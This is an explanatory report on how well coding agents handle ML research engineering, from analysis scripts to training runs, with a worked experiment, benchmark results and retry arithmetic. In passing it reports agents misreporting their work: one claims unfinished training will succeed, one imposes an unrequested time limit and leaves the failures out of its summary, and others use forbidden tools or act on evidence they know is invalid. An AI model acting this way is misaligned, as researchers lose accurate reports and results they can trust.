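# Which machine-learning research engineering tasks coding agents handle well, from analysis scripts to distributed training

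## What machine-learning research engineering consists of

Machine-learning research engineering is the work of building, running, debugging and analysing machine-learning experiments. Choosing what to study is a separate job, though the same person often does both. The engineer writes the code that trains a model, keeps the computers running during training, measures what the trained model does, and turns the measurements into a plot or table from which someone can draw a conclusion. Researchers now hand much of this work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code, run commands and act on the output over many steps. Agents do some parts much better than others, which matters for AI safety because much safety research consists of experiments of this sort.

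### A small experiment from start to finish

In a hypothetical experiment, a safety researcher wants to know whether a model that learns to flatter people about their writing also becomes more likely to agree with their factual errors. She downloads a small language model and writes 2,000 short conversations in which an assistant praises bad essays. She will train the model further on these conversations (fine-tuning), then ask it 400 questions in which the user states something false and count how often it agrees.

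Her first engineering task is to prepare the dataset. She has to convert the conversations to the model's input format, remove duplicates, and check that the dataset contains none of the 400 test questions.

Next comes the training script. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the result depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. The loss measures how badly these predictions fit the training text. For a text of N tokens it is

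L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

A model that gives the right next token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of conversations, moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch:

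new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Most training programs use a refinement of this rule, but the learning rate still sets the size of the step. A training run is the whole sequence of steps. Each step takes so much arithmetic that she runs it on a GPU, a chip that does many multiplications at once. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights on disk, so that she doesn't lose the whole run in a crash and can test the model later. She monitors the run as it proceeds. The loss should fall quickly and then level off, and a sudden jump usually means something has gone wrong.

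To test the result, she needs an evaluation harness, which is software that gives the model the questions, collects and scores its answers, and reports the total. She runs it on the original model first. The model agrees with 48 of the 400 false statements, or 12%.

She does not know which learning rate to use. If it is too small, the model hardly changes, and if it is too large, training damages the model and it answers with nonsense. So she runs a hyperparameter sweep, a set of training runs with different settings, to try five learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001. She runs each one with three seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the conversations. A coding agent writes the script that queues the fifteen runs and evaluates each one.

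At the three larger learning rates, the model agrees with false statements far more often than it did before training. At the two smallest, all six runs agree with the same 48 statements as the original model. Runs with different seeds should differ at least a little, so these results aren't good evidence that gentle training on flattery does no harm. She traces the problem to a file name. The training script named each checkpoint after its learning rate, and Python writes 0.00001 as "1e-05". The evaluation script looked for a folder called "0.00001", found none, and loaded the original model instead.

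Nothing crashed and every number was plausible, but the results were wrong. Engineers call a fault that goes unnoticed in this way a silent bug. Because the checkpoints are still on disk, she can repeat the six evaluations without retraining.

Last, she plots the agreement rate against the learning rate, with one dot for each seed and a line at 12% for the original model. With 400 questions, the standard error on that 12% is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 1.6 percentage points, so she should not draw conclusions from a difference of one or two points. Drawing the plot takes minutes, but interpreting it is harder, and she nearly misinterpreted it.

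### Epoch AI's list of tasks

The example leaves out many tasks, such as splitting training across several GPUs when a model is too large for one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a fuller list, breaking the research workflow of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations that economists use to track automation across the US economy. O*NET itself is too coarse to describe AI research. Its entry for computer research scientists begins with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do.

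The tasks fall into the six phases that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses to classify the company's own use of coding agents: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. In the example, choosing the question about flattery belongs to Decide, and choosing five learning rates and three seeds belongs to Design. Building the dataset, training script and harness belongs to Build, carrying out the fifteen runs to Run, and making the plot to Analyze.

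The Run category covers monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping a model available to the public. Only monitoring has a counterpart in the small experiment. The list describes the work of a company that trains and sells large models, and an academic safety group would not need some of it.

Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. For the researcher's evaluation step, the scale would read roughly as follows.

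| Rating | Label | What it would mean for evaluating the fifteen models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | She writes and runs everything herself |
| 1 | Marginal | She looks up a command now and then |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the script; she drives the work and reviews all of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI writes large pieces under close direction; she makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
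| 4 | Leads | She asks for the evaluation in a sentence, corrects the agent's course and approves the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | The evaluation gets done with little or no involvement from her |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, not test results. Epoch AI calls them "quite subjective" and suggests that internal benchmarks could one day replace them. The taxonomy came from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch AI published it in a newsletter whose posts represent only their authors' views. The scale also records who does the work, not whether the work is correct, and better measurement would not change that. An agent that wrote the faulty evaluation script from a one-sentence request, and had it approved, would have earned a 4.

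How the authors drew up the list is at least as useful as the numbers. They split a task wherever they thought AI would automate two parts of it at very different times. They also considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development, but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing experiment code would have appeared under several.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Two years earlier, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the same organisation's *Automation of AI R&D*. Four of them had helped to develop large language models. The interviews covered their daily work and what they expected AI to take over within five years. Eight people are too few for a survey, and their estimates were rough, but the interviews are valuable now because they record which tasks looked easy before coding agents were in wide use.

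| Kind of work | In the example | Expectation in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype engineering | Dataset and scripts | Easier to automate | Code assistants would probably keep improving |
| Debugging | Tracing the missing checkpoints | Easier | Fixes are easier to verify, and even simple ones save time |
| Monitoring training runs | Watching the loss | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
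| Detailed planning | Choosing learning rates and seeds | Unclear | Disagreement about how formulaic it is |
| Performance engineering | None | Unclear | Mixed opinions on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Organising distributed training | None; a larger model would need it | Unclear | Training data leaves out many of the details |
| Analysing results | Deciding what the plot shows | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations |
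| High-level planning | Picking the question | Harder | Needs new ideas |

All eight expected automation to reach coding and debugging before hypotheses and analysis. Two thought that within five years agents would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, which corresponds to a 4 or more on the later scale. The other six expected better assistance but little full automation, roughly a 2 or a 3. One of them thought a 20 to 50% productivity gain was an optimistic ceiling for an assistant that works alongside a person.

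Owen also showed the interviewees two test tasks and asked what would follow if an agent could do such work. The first task was to replace a model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, then fine-tune and evaluate the model. Five of the eight interviewees said an agent that could do this would speed up AI research significantly. The second task was to find a timing error among operations running in parallel on a GPU, and six of the eight said an agent that could do that would also speed up research significantly.

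The objections are more informative than the count. Three interviewees pointed out that a bug with an error message may be much easier to fix than a program that runs and gives the wrong answer, and one of the sceptics said that help with wrong answers would be "infinitely more useful". Another asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed. The method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake, and if she has to read all the code to find out which, the agent may have saved her very little work. One doubted that researchers should hand over the coding at all in new research, because writing the code is how they learn which decisions went into the result.

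The broad order of the 2024 expectations still holds, though the entry on monitoring now looks doubtful. The interviewees thought monitoring was a good candidate for automation, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds only limited data on how well AI does it, and describes monitoring large runs as tricky work that depends on rules of thumb and quick interventions. The paper also reports that AI systems already help analyze results by drawing plots and picking out patterns across runs. This has little bearing on the 2024 entry on interpretation, which covered deciding whether results confirm a hypothesis, studying examples to form new hypotheses, and working out why a system behaves as it does.

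### Where the evidence comes from

Public benchmarks, AI companies' internal tests, and records of what people use agents for are better evidence than opinions and ratings. Each has a serious weakness, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a strong result from any one.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which outsiders can inspect and often run. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, built one from seven realistic research-engineering tasks and collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts working under conditions equivalent to the agents'. The models in that first comparison, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, but the design is still good because it compares agents with skilled people doing the same work.

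Benchmark tasks are small and clean compared with real research. Someone has already prepared the files, stated the goal and decided what counts as success, and in real research that preparation is often most of the difficulty. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with running five projects at once in a million-line codebase, with no clear criterion of success. Benchmark answers can also end up in a model's training data. One of Owen's interviewees suggested taking bugs from public programming forums, but acknowledged that a model might remember the published answer.

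Companies can test agents on their own code and clusters, using problems their staff recently faced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. That is fair, but the companies also choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds existing evidence insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research and criticises the public's dependence on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Outsiders may also find the scoring hard to assess. OpenAI uses an automated classifier, itself an agent, to measure how often agents succeed at its researchers' tasks, and excludes cases where the outcome was uncertain. Such a classifier might miss silent bugs and count the work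 as a success.

Usage data come from logs of real work and record how many tokens agents produced, on which kinds of task, and for how many hours. Because the tasks were not set as tests, the data avoid the artificiality of benchmarks. They are good evidence of what researchers find worth delegating but poor evidence that the work was right. Chan and colleagues note that little is known about how often errors introduced by AI get past human review. In the flattery experiment, six of the agent's fifteen results belonged to the wrong model, but usage logs would have shown only that it wrote an evaluation script, ran it on fifteen models and returned fifteen numbers.

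## What makes one task harder for an agent than another

The faulty evaluation script in the flattery experiment needed only a one-line fix. The agent would probably have made it within a minute if the script had stopped with a "folder not found" error, but the script ran to the end and nothing prompted the agent to look again. A task's difficulty must therefore depend on more than how hard the code is to write.

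### Seven candidate causes

Seven properties might make a task harder for an agent. One is the length of the feedback loop, which is the time it takes to change code, run it and learn whether the change worked.

| Property | Easier for an agent | Harder for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the feedback loop | A plotting script that runs in seconds | A training method whose effect shows after six hours |
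| Loud or silent failure | The program stops with an error message | The program finishes with plausible wrong numbers |
| Cost of a run | A test on one GPU | A run that occupies a thousand GPUs |
| Clarity of the goal | "Make these tests pass" | "Find out why the results look odd" |
| Similar public code | A standard fine-tuning script | A method nobody has published |
| Private code and unwritten knowledge | Everything relevant is in the folder | Only a colleague remembers which copy of the dataset is corrupt |
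| Reproducibility of the fault | The same batch crashes the program every time | One machine in hundreds fails every few days |

Machine learning tends towards the right-hand column. EuroPython's *Why Coding Agents Fail at ML (and How to Fix It)* (2026), a conference poster based on a practising data scientist's experience rather than measurements, gives one reason. A quick test can often show whether an ordinary software feature works, but machine-learning code has to be correct and then also produce good results, which can only be measured after training and evaluation. Agents also change several things in one step, so nobody can tell which change produced the result.

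Reproducibility gets less attention than the other properties, but it came up in Owen's interviews. Sceptics thought his GPU timing task was too simple to reveal much, partly because its error was clear and happened every time.

The table does not include task size, an obvious possible source of difficulty. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 software repair tasks that an agent using one open model had attempted about five times each. Their statistical model used only the known correct fix and the layout of the code. It could tell a task the agent had solved at least once from one it had never solved 86% of the time. Features of the request's wording, such as ambiguous pronouns, gave an accuracy of only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent did worst when the fix was scattered across a large codebase.

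Size alone can't explain difficulty, however. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) identifies 12 tasks that none of 19 agents solved, although each needs at most ten changes in a single file and human annotators had rated them easy. A few of these tasks may have faulty tests that reject a correct fix. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) also finds that the number of edits is a poor guide to difficulty, and points to how much code the agent has to understand first. Scattered fixes in large codebases may be hard for the same reason.

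Agents need complete information in their instructions, even though the wording has only a weak effect. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 command-line tasks by removing one kind of information at a time or making it vague, with five models in each of four agent programs. When the instructions included everything, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs. Completion fell to 13.8% without the goal, and to 21.0% without context such as which data source to trust. A vague goal lowered completion almost as much as a missing one, to 25.9%.

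Part of that drop was inevitable, because an agent can't reliably produce a report that no one has described, and agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply. But in three of the four programs, agents asked a question in only about a tenth of the runs with incomplete information.

When the agent was not given the rules, completion stayed at 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one of them. The designers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, so this result doesn't show how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work. Still, if a researcher forgets to say that the 400 test questions are off limits for training, the agent could train on them and return a model whose high score is meaningless.

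### A model of retrying

Simple arithmetic shows how some of these properties combine. Suppose an agent checks each attempt and starts over until one passes. Each attempt is right with probability p. The check passes all right work, and it passes wrong work with probability m, the false-pass rate. An attempt is therefore right and passes with probability p, or is wrong and passes with probability (1−p)m.

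Chance that an attempt passes = p + (1−p)m

Expected number of attempts = 1 / (p + (1−p)m)

Share of accepted work that is wrong = (1−p)m / (p + (1−p)m)

As an illustration, suppose an attempt is correct with probability p = 0.5, and a wrong attempt passes the check with probability m. A script with a one-minute loop and good tests might have m = 0.05. An attempt then passes with probability 0.525, so the agent needs 1.9 attempts on average, and 0.025/0.525, or 4.8%, of accepted work is wrong. A change to a training method, with a six-hour loop and no check except that the loss curve looks normal, might have m = 0.8. An attempt then passes with probability 0.9, the job takes 6.7 hours on average, and 44% of accepted work is wrong. Swapping the checks between the two tasks separates the effect of the loop from the effect of the check.

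| Loop | False-pass rate | Average time until something passes | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.05 | 1.9 minutes | 4.8% |
| One minute | 0.8 | 1.1 minutes | 44% |
| Six hours | 0.05 | 11.4 hours | 4.8% |
| Six hours | 0.8 | 6.7 hours | 44% |

In the model, loop length affects only the waiting time, and the false-pass rate determines how much accepted work is wrong. In practice the two are linked, because a strict check on a slow job takes a long time. To confirm that a training method helps, the researcher has to repeat the six-hour run with several seeds. Accepting the first run that looks normal is tempting, and this weaker check even seems more efficient, because the job is accepted almost five hours sooner.

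Whether using the agent is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Accepted work contains p/((1−p)m) right results for every wrong one, which is 20 with the strict check and 1.25 with the weak one. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, using the agent with the weak check is worse than using no agent.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much retrying helps on short programming problems when the check is imperfect. They let models retry until their code passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger hidden set to see which solutions were correct. Extra attempts don't make a wrong solution less likely to pass the basic tests, so accuracy had a ceiling that no amount of computing could raise. When a wrong solution counted as four times as bad as a right one was good, the best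 limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Those models are now obsolete, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model whose solutions are checked imperfectly.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 agent runs on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which faulty code passed its tests. That is 17% of all runs. The false-pass rate, m, is a share of only the runs that produced faulty code, so for this kind of fault it must be at least 17%. Tests can also reject correct code, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out, and the model does not account for this. Such rejections are common enough to matter in machine learning, because an unlucky seed can make a real improvement look like a failure.

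### Why attempts are not independent

Al-Haque and Johnson's data don't fit the model's assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The agent solved 49.8% of tasks every time, 32.5% never, and 17.7% only some of the time. Its average success rate was 59%. If every task had that same chance, five independent attempts would give mixed results on about 92% of tasks.

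When tasks vary in difficulty, much more of the accepted work can be wrong, even if the average p stays the same. Suppose that in the one-minute loop, with m = 0.05, half the tasks have p = 0.95 and the other half p = 0.05. The average p is still 0.5, but the average wait rises from 1.9 to 5.7 minutes and the wrong share from 4.8% to 24%, with almost all the errors in the hard half. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, models likewise solved the easy problems within a few tries, and false passes became more common among those that were left. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same formula for mathematical answers. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed, they found more false ones among problems that had needed more attempts, so a result that passes on the tenth try deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

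An agent can also repeat the same mistake across attempts at a task. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 bug reports from public Python projects. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, and 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. All five fixes failed on 19 of the 50 bugs, compared with about three expected if every attempt had an independent 44% chance of passing. The failed fixes for a given bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs. Any two fixes for the same bug will have something in common, which inflates this difference, but the result fits the idea that the model kept misreading the report in the same way. Asking GPT-5 to explain its understanding before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

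An automatic test will normally give the same verdict each time an agent submits the same wrong fix, so retrying it just uses up the budget. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes agents on machine-learning tasks that repeated useless edits until they hit their limits, although the strongest models mostly avoided this and instead failed by scoring below the baseline. Because agents can repeat the same mistake, five attempts that agree are weak evidence that the answer is right.

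Retrying can also work better than the model predicts, because a loud failure usually comes with information, such as a line number, that makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. A silent failure gives the agent no such information. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 agent runs, finds that failures usually start early, when the agent is mistaken about something, and often stay hidden until it is too late to recover. Retrying later steps won't help much if the mistake is in an early one.

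### Three rival explanations

The seven properties suggest three broader explanations for why agents do some engineering better than other engineering.

According to the feedback explanation, agents do well where a quick, reliable check exists. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. Good checks help an agent while it works, and they also let a company train models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that score well. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* shows how slow and coarse feedback can distort that training. Quick attempts return their scores sooner, so training favours fast but mediocre solutions. A program that is nearly right also gets the same score as one that crashes while loading the data. If feedback matters most,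 agents should do well at work that is hard for people but easy to score, such as writing fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip.

According to the training-data explanation, agents do well where public code contains many similar examples and badly where it contains few, even when a perfect check is available. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* offers some support, because agents struggled to compare programs with renamed variables. But renaming removes useful clues as well as making the code less familiar, and it would slow a human reader down too.

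The missing-context explanation is that the agent has the skill but lacks facts that experienced colleagues know. If so, a skilled engineer on her first day would struggle in the same places, and good written notes would help both. There is little evidence on whether notes help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gave two agents either no notes about a codebase, all of them, or a selection. On one task, the Claude agent passed one of three runs without notes, two of three with all the notes, and one of three with the selection. Three runs are too few to distinguish the effects of these conditions. Notes also can't raise the pass rate on a task that an agent always passes, and on 6 of the 15 shared tasks, only one of the two agents passed some runs and failed others.

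| Test | If feedback matters most | If training data matters most | If missing context matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual method, complete instructions, quick strict test | Agents do well | Agents do badly | Agents do well |
| Familiar method, complete instructions, no reliable check | Silent mistakes remain | Agents do well | Agents do well |
| Private codebase, with full notes added | Little change unless the check improves | Little change | Large improvement |
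| Better check added, nothing else changed | Large improvement | Little change | Little change |

Many real tasks are hard for several reasons at once, so an agent's failure doesn't show which one was responsible. For example, a company's scripts for running jobs on its cluster are private, poorly documented and slow to test, and any of the three could explain a failure. Failure to find reinforcement-learning bugs that raise no error is more informative when the method is standard and has plenty of public examples, because unfamiliarity is then a less likely explanation.

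### ML-Dev-Bench, an early comparison

*ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, February 2025) tested five combinations of a model and an agent program on 30 tasks covering several kinds of machine-learning engineering. The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are long out of date, so the scores don't reflect current agents, but the ranking of the task categories is still of interest.

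| Category | Example | Best combination | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset handling | Download images and load the right set of labels | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Connecting tools | Add experiment logging | 1 of 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Model training | Fine-tune an image classifier | 5 of 6 | 16 of 30 |
| Debugging | Fix arrays whose shapes don't match | 4 of 7 | 12 of 35 |
| Model implementation | Write a new form of attention | 2 of 7 | 4 of 35 |
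| Improving performance | Beat a baseline image classifier | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Success fell as tasks became longer and more open-ended. But the categories are small and differ in several ways. Improving a baseline gives slower feedback than downloading a dataset and leaves more for the agent to decide, so the bottom row can't show which difference mattered.

One agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started long training runs but stopped working before they finished, reporting that training should complete and reach the required performance. The same agent correctly prepared a dataset of noisily labelled images when that was the whole task, but failed at the same operation inside a longer training task. Unfamiliar code probably wasn't the reason, since the agent had shown that it could do the work. The length of the task might be enough to explain the failure. An agent that gets each step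 right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes completes ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time.

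## Analysis code, plots and rerunning published results

Analysis code has nearly everything that makes work easy for an agent. In the flattery experiment, the analysis begins once the fifteen runs have finished and each has left a log of 400 scored answers. The script then has five jobs:

1. Load the logs, which should give 15 × 400 = 6,000 rows, one for each answer.
2. Join the answers to a table of settings, so that every row has a learning rate and a seed, and filter out runs that don't belong, such as an abandoned trial.
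3. Average the 400 answers in each run, then the three runs at each learning rate.
4. Compute the uncertainty of each average.
5. Draw the figure.

An agent can write a simple plotting script in a minute or two and run it in seconds. The task suits agents because public code is full of similar scripts and many mistakes are easy to catch. A misspelt column name stops the program with an error, and the researcher can see whether the labels overlap. In Marginally Interesting's *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, a machine-learning practitioner describes an agent that was excellent at plots and throwaway scripts but bad at doubting its results. The agent put a 30-second limit on a simulation without being asked. Nine of 20 runs hit the limit, and the agent's summary left that out. These are one person's anecdotes, but a plot of the results would hide this kind of fault.

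A reader glancing at a figure can spot an empty panel or an absurd scale, but can't see which rows went into each dot. Suppose the settings table lists a restarted run twice. The join then duplicates that run's 400 answers, and if the script pools all the answers at a learning rate, the run counts double. Or suppose the two tables write the same learning rate differently, as the training and evaluation scripts did. A join that keeps only matching rows then drops three runs without a warning. A line that stops the script unless the joined table has exactly 6,000 rows would catch both faults.

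### Crashed attempts and the average

Missing values cause a subtler error. Suppose a model makes 1,000 rollouts (recorded attempts at a task). It succeeds in 528 and fails in 352. The other 120 crash, leaving their scores blank in the log. An average that skips blanks gives 528/880, or 60%. Counting crashes as failures gives 528/1,000, or 52.8%.

Pandas, the standard Python library for tables, skips missing values by default when it computes a mean, so an agent that writes the most natural line of code reports 60% without deciding how to treat the missing values.

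The right figure depends on why the rollouts crashed. If the model wrote programs that used up all the memory, the crashes are its failures and 52.8% is the fair score. If a machine lost power, 60% may be a reasonable estimate, as long as the lost tasks were no harder than the rest. Without the crashes, the model could have scored anything from 52.8% to 64.8%.

The choice can also reverse a comparison, as with a second model that rarely crashes:

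| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 1,000 rollouts | 528 | 560 |
| Crashes | 120 | 10 |
| Success rate, skipping crashes | 60.0% | 56.6% |
| Success rate, counting crashes as failures | 52.8% | 56.0% |

Both versions of the bar chart would look fine, because a figure like 60% doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. The easiest safeguard is to print the number of attempts behind each bar, so that a researcher who expected 1,000 and sees 880 has a reason to ask why.

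### Error bars that are too small

Another common statistical error is to treat repeated measurements as independent. Suppose the three seeds at one learning rate, with 400 answers each, give agreement rates of 30%, 34% and 41%, with a mean of 35%. A script that pools the 1,200 answers computes a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,200), or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 35% ± 3 points. But the 400 answers from each run come from the same trained model, so the seed's effect on that model is common to all of them. The standard error should instead be based on the three run averages. Their standard deviation is 5.6 points, so the standard error is 5.6/√3, or 3.2 points. With only three values, a 95% interval also has to extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of about two, which makes it 35% ± 14 points.

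Repeated attempts at the same question cause the same trouble. If there are n rollouts in all, k for each question, and a share p of them succeed, then

standard error = √( p(1−p)/n × (1 + (k−1)ρ) )

ρ measures how alike the outcomes of attempts at the same question are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than outcomes on different questions, and 1 when they are identical. For 1,000 rollouts, with ten attempts at each of 100 questions and a 52.8% success rate, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at ρ = 0 and 3.7 at ρ = 0.5. Real values of ρ can be higher than 0.5, as in Al-Haque and Johnson's data, where about 82% of tasks had the same outcome on every attempt.

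One remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping all the attempts at each one together, and measure how much the average varies. There is little evidence on how often agents get this wrong, because few tests check for it. *Fisher-R1* (2026) points out that data-analysis benchmarks typically check whether the code runs and the final answer matches, but not whether the statistical procedure was valid.

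### How agents score on data analysis

Plotting benchmarks have a similar gap. *PlotGen-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that reproduces a given plot in any of five Python libraries, and *RealChart2Code* (2026) does something similar with real data and only Matplotlib. Matching a target picture is a fair test of drawing, but it doesn't test well whether an agent would have chosen the right rows to plot.

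Tests of whole analyses are more useful here, and most of the failures they find are silent. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing data-analysis agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580, and on 405 of those it gave a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. One of those tasks was to put two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without specifying how to match the rows, and produced a tidy table with 25 rows instead of five.

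Yan and colleagues then built a system that checks each operation against what the agent has already seen of the data. It rejects a join with no matching rule, for example, or a filter for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Most of the reduction was in data-transformation mistakes, which fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Wrong choices of what to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect a malformed join much more easily than a selection of runs that differs from what the researcher wanted.

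More information about the data helps with those choices. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about European statistics, three times each, under four conditions.

| What the model received | Exactly right | Runnable answers that were silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus a card explaining the dataset's codes and units | 51.1% | 33.3% |
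| The card, and up to two retries with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The card, and up to two retries without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

With the card, the number of answers that used the wrong filters fell from 39 of 90 to four. This supports the missing-context explanation better than the small test of context files did, at least where the missing facts are definitions that fit on a card. Surprisingly, the error messages did not improve the retries. That result is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and the model ran with its reasoning switched off, so a full agent might make better use of the messages.

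The strongest current models still struggle when they have to work out the definitions themselves. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a simulated food-delivery company, exported to a database of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The true answers are known from the simulation, and the agents have to reconstruct them. Of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 34.8% of the 210 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6%.

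Many of the failed runs applied sound methods to the wrong thing. One task was to count the location reports that couriers' phones had sent each month. The app sent one every half hour while a courier was idle, but the database kept only one an hour, and 46 of 47 completed runs got every monthly total wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. Of the dashboard tables that agents built with the correct structure, 66.9% scored zero for their values. The agents were also overconfident in their forecasts. Their 80% intervals contained the true value only 44.8% of the time.

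Tomitsuka and colleagues work at TextQL, which has a commercial interest in data agents, and they ran each model once per task at each setting. A folder of training logs is also far simpler than their database, so the 34.8% score doesn't estimate how often an agent would get the flattery plot right. The types of mistake are more relevant to the researcher than the score, because training logs also have unwritten definitions, such as which restarted run replaced which.

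Agents sometimes notice a problem with their evidence and act on it anyway. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes decisions where the evidence is invalid and the agent should not go ahead. Experts who audited a sample of the final reports estimated that agents acted on the invalid evidence in 47% of these decisions (interval 31% to 61%).

### Different conclusions from the same data

Each question so far has had a right answer, but often several defensible analyses disagree. In one study, 29 teams of human analysts used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

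Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with agents, using that dataset and two others. They fixed the quantity to estimate and let the agents choose the rest, such as which other variables to adjust for. A separate AI auditor read all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. The runs that passed still reached different conclusions. For example, estimates of whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy views ranged from negative to positive.

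The instructions also affected the answer. Agents told to look hard for support, including by trying many analyses until one worked, upheld the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible. Part of that gap comes from agents obeying a request for bad practice, and the auditor rejected 57% of those runs. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. However, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents that took on opposing prior beliefs reached different and often opposite conclusions in four fields. The models that Bertran and colleagues used, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, but a better model would still have to choose between defensible methods.

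Agents given identical instructions can reach different results, as *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found on a single task. A researcher who asks an agent to "show that flattery training increases agreement with errors" should therefore trust the result less than if she had asked whether it does. She should also decide how to treat crashes and exclusions before she sees the results. It is now easy to run several independent analyses, and their spread is informative if she reports all of them. A checklist of known choices would not be enough, because *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the analysis decisions Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their prepared categories.

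### CORE-Bench

When an agent reruns a published analysis, the paper's authors have already made those choices. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests such reruns with 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets the paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group in a figure has the highest median.

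The best score at that level was about 20% in 2024, and Anthropic says the benchmark was saturated fifteen months later. Newer models did not always score higher. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran many models under the same conditions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% while the newer GPT-5 scored 26.7%. Both used CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own agent program, which runs the model's commands and returns the results.

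Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, and 78% when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher from outside the benchmark team, ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. The benchmark's maintainers then checked the remaining failures by hand, as they describe in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. On eight tasks, the grader had marked correct answers wrong, in some cases because of tiny rounding differences. A ninth task was impossible because the link to its dataset was dead. The corrected score was 95%.

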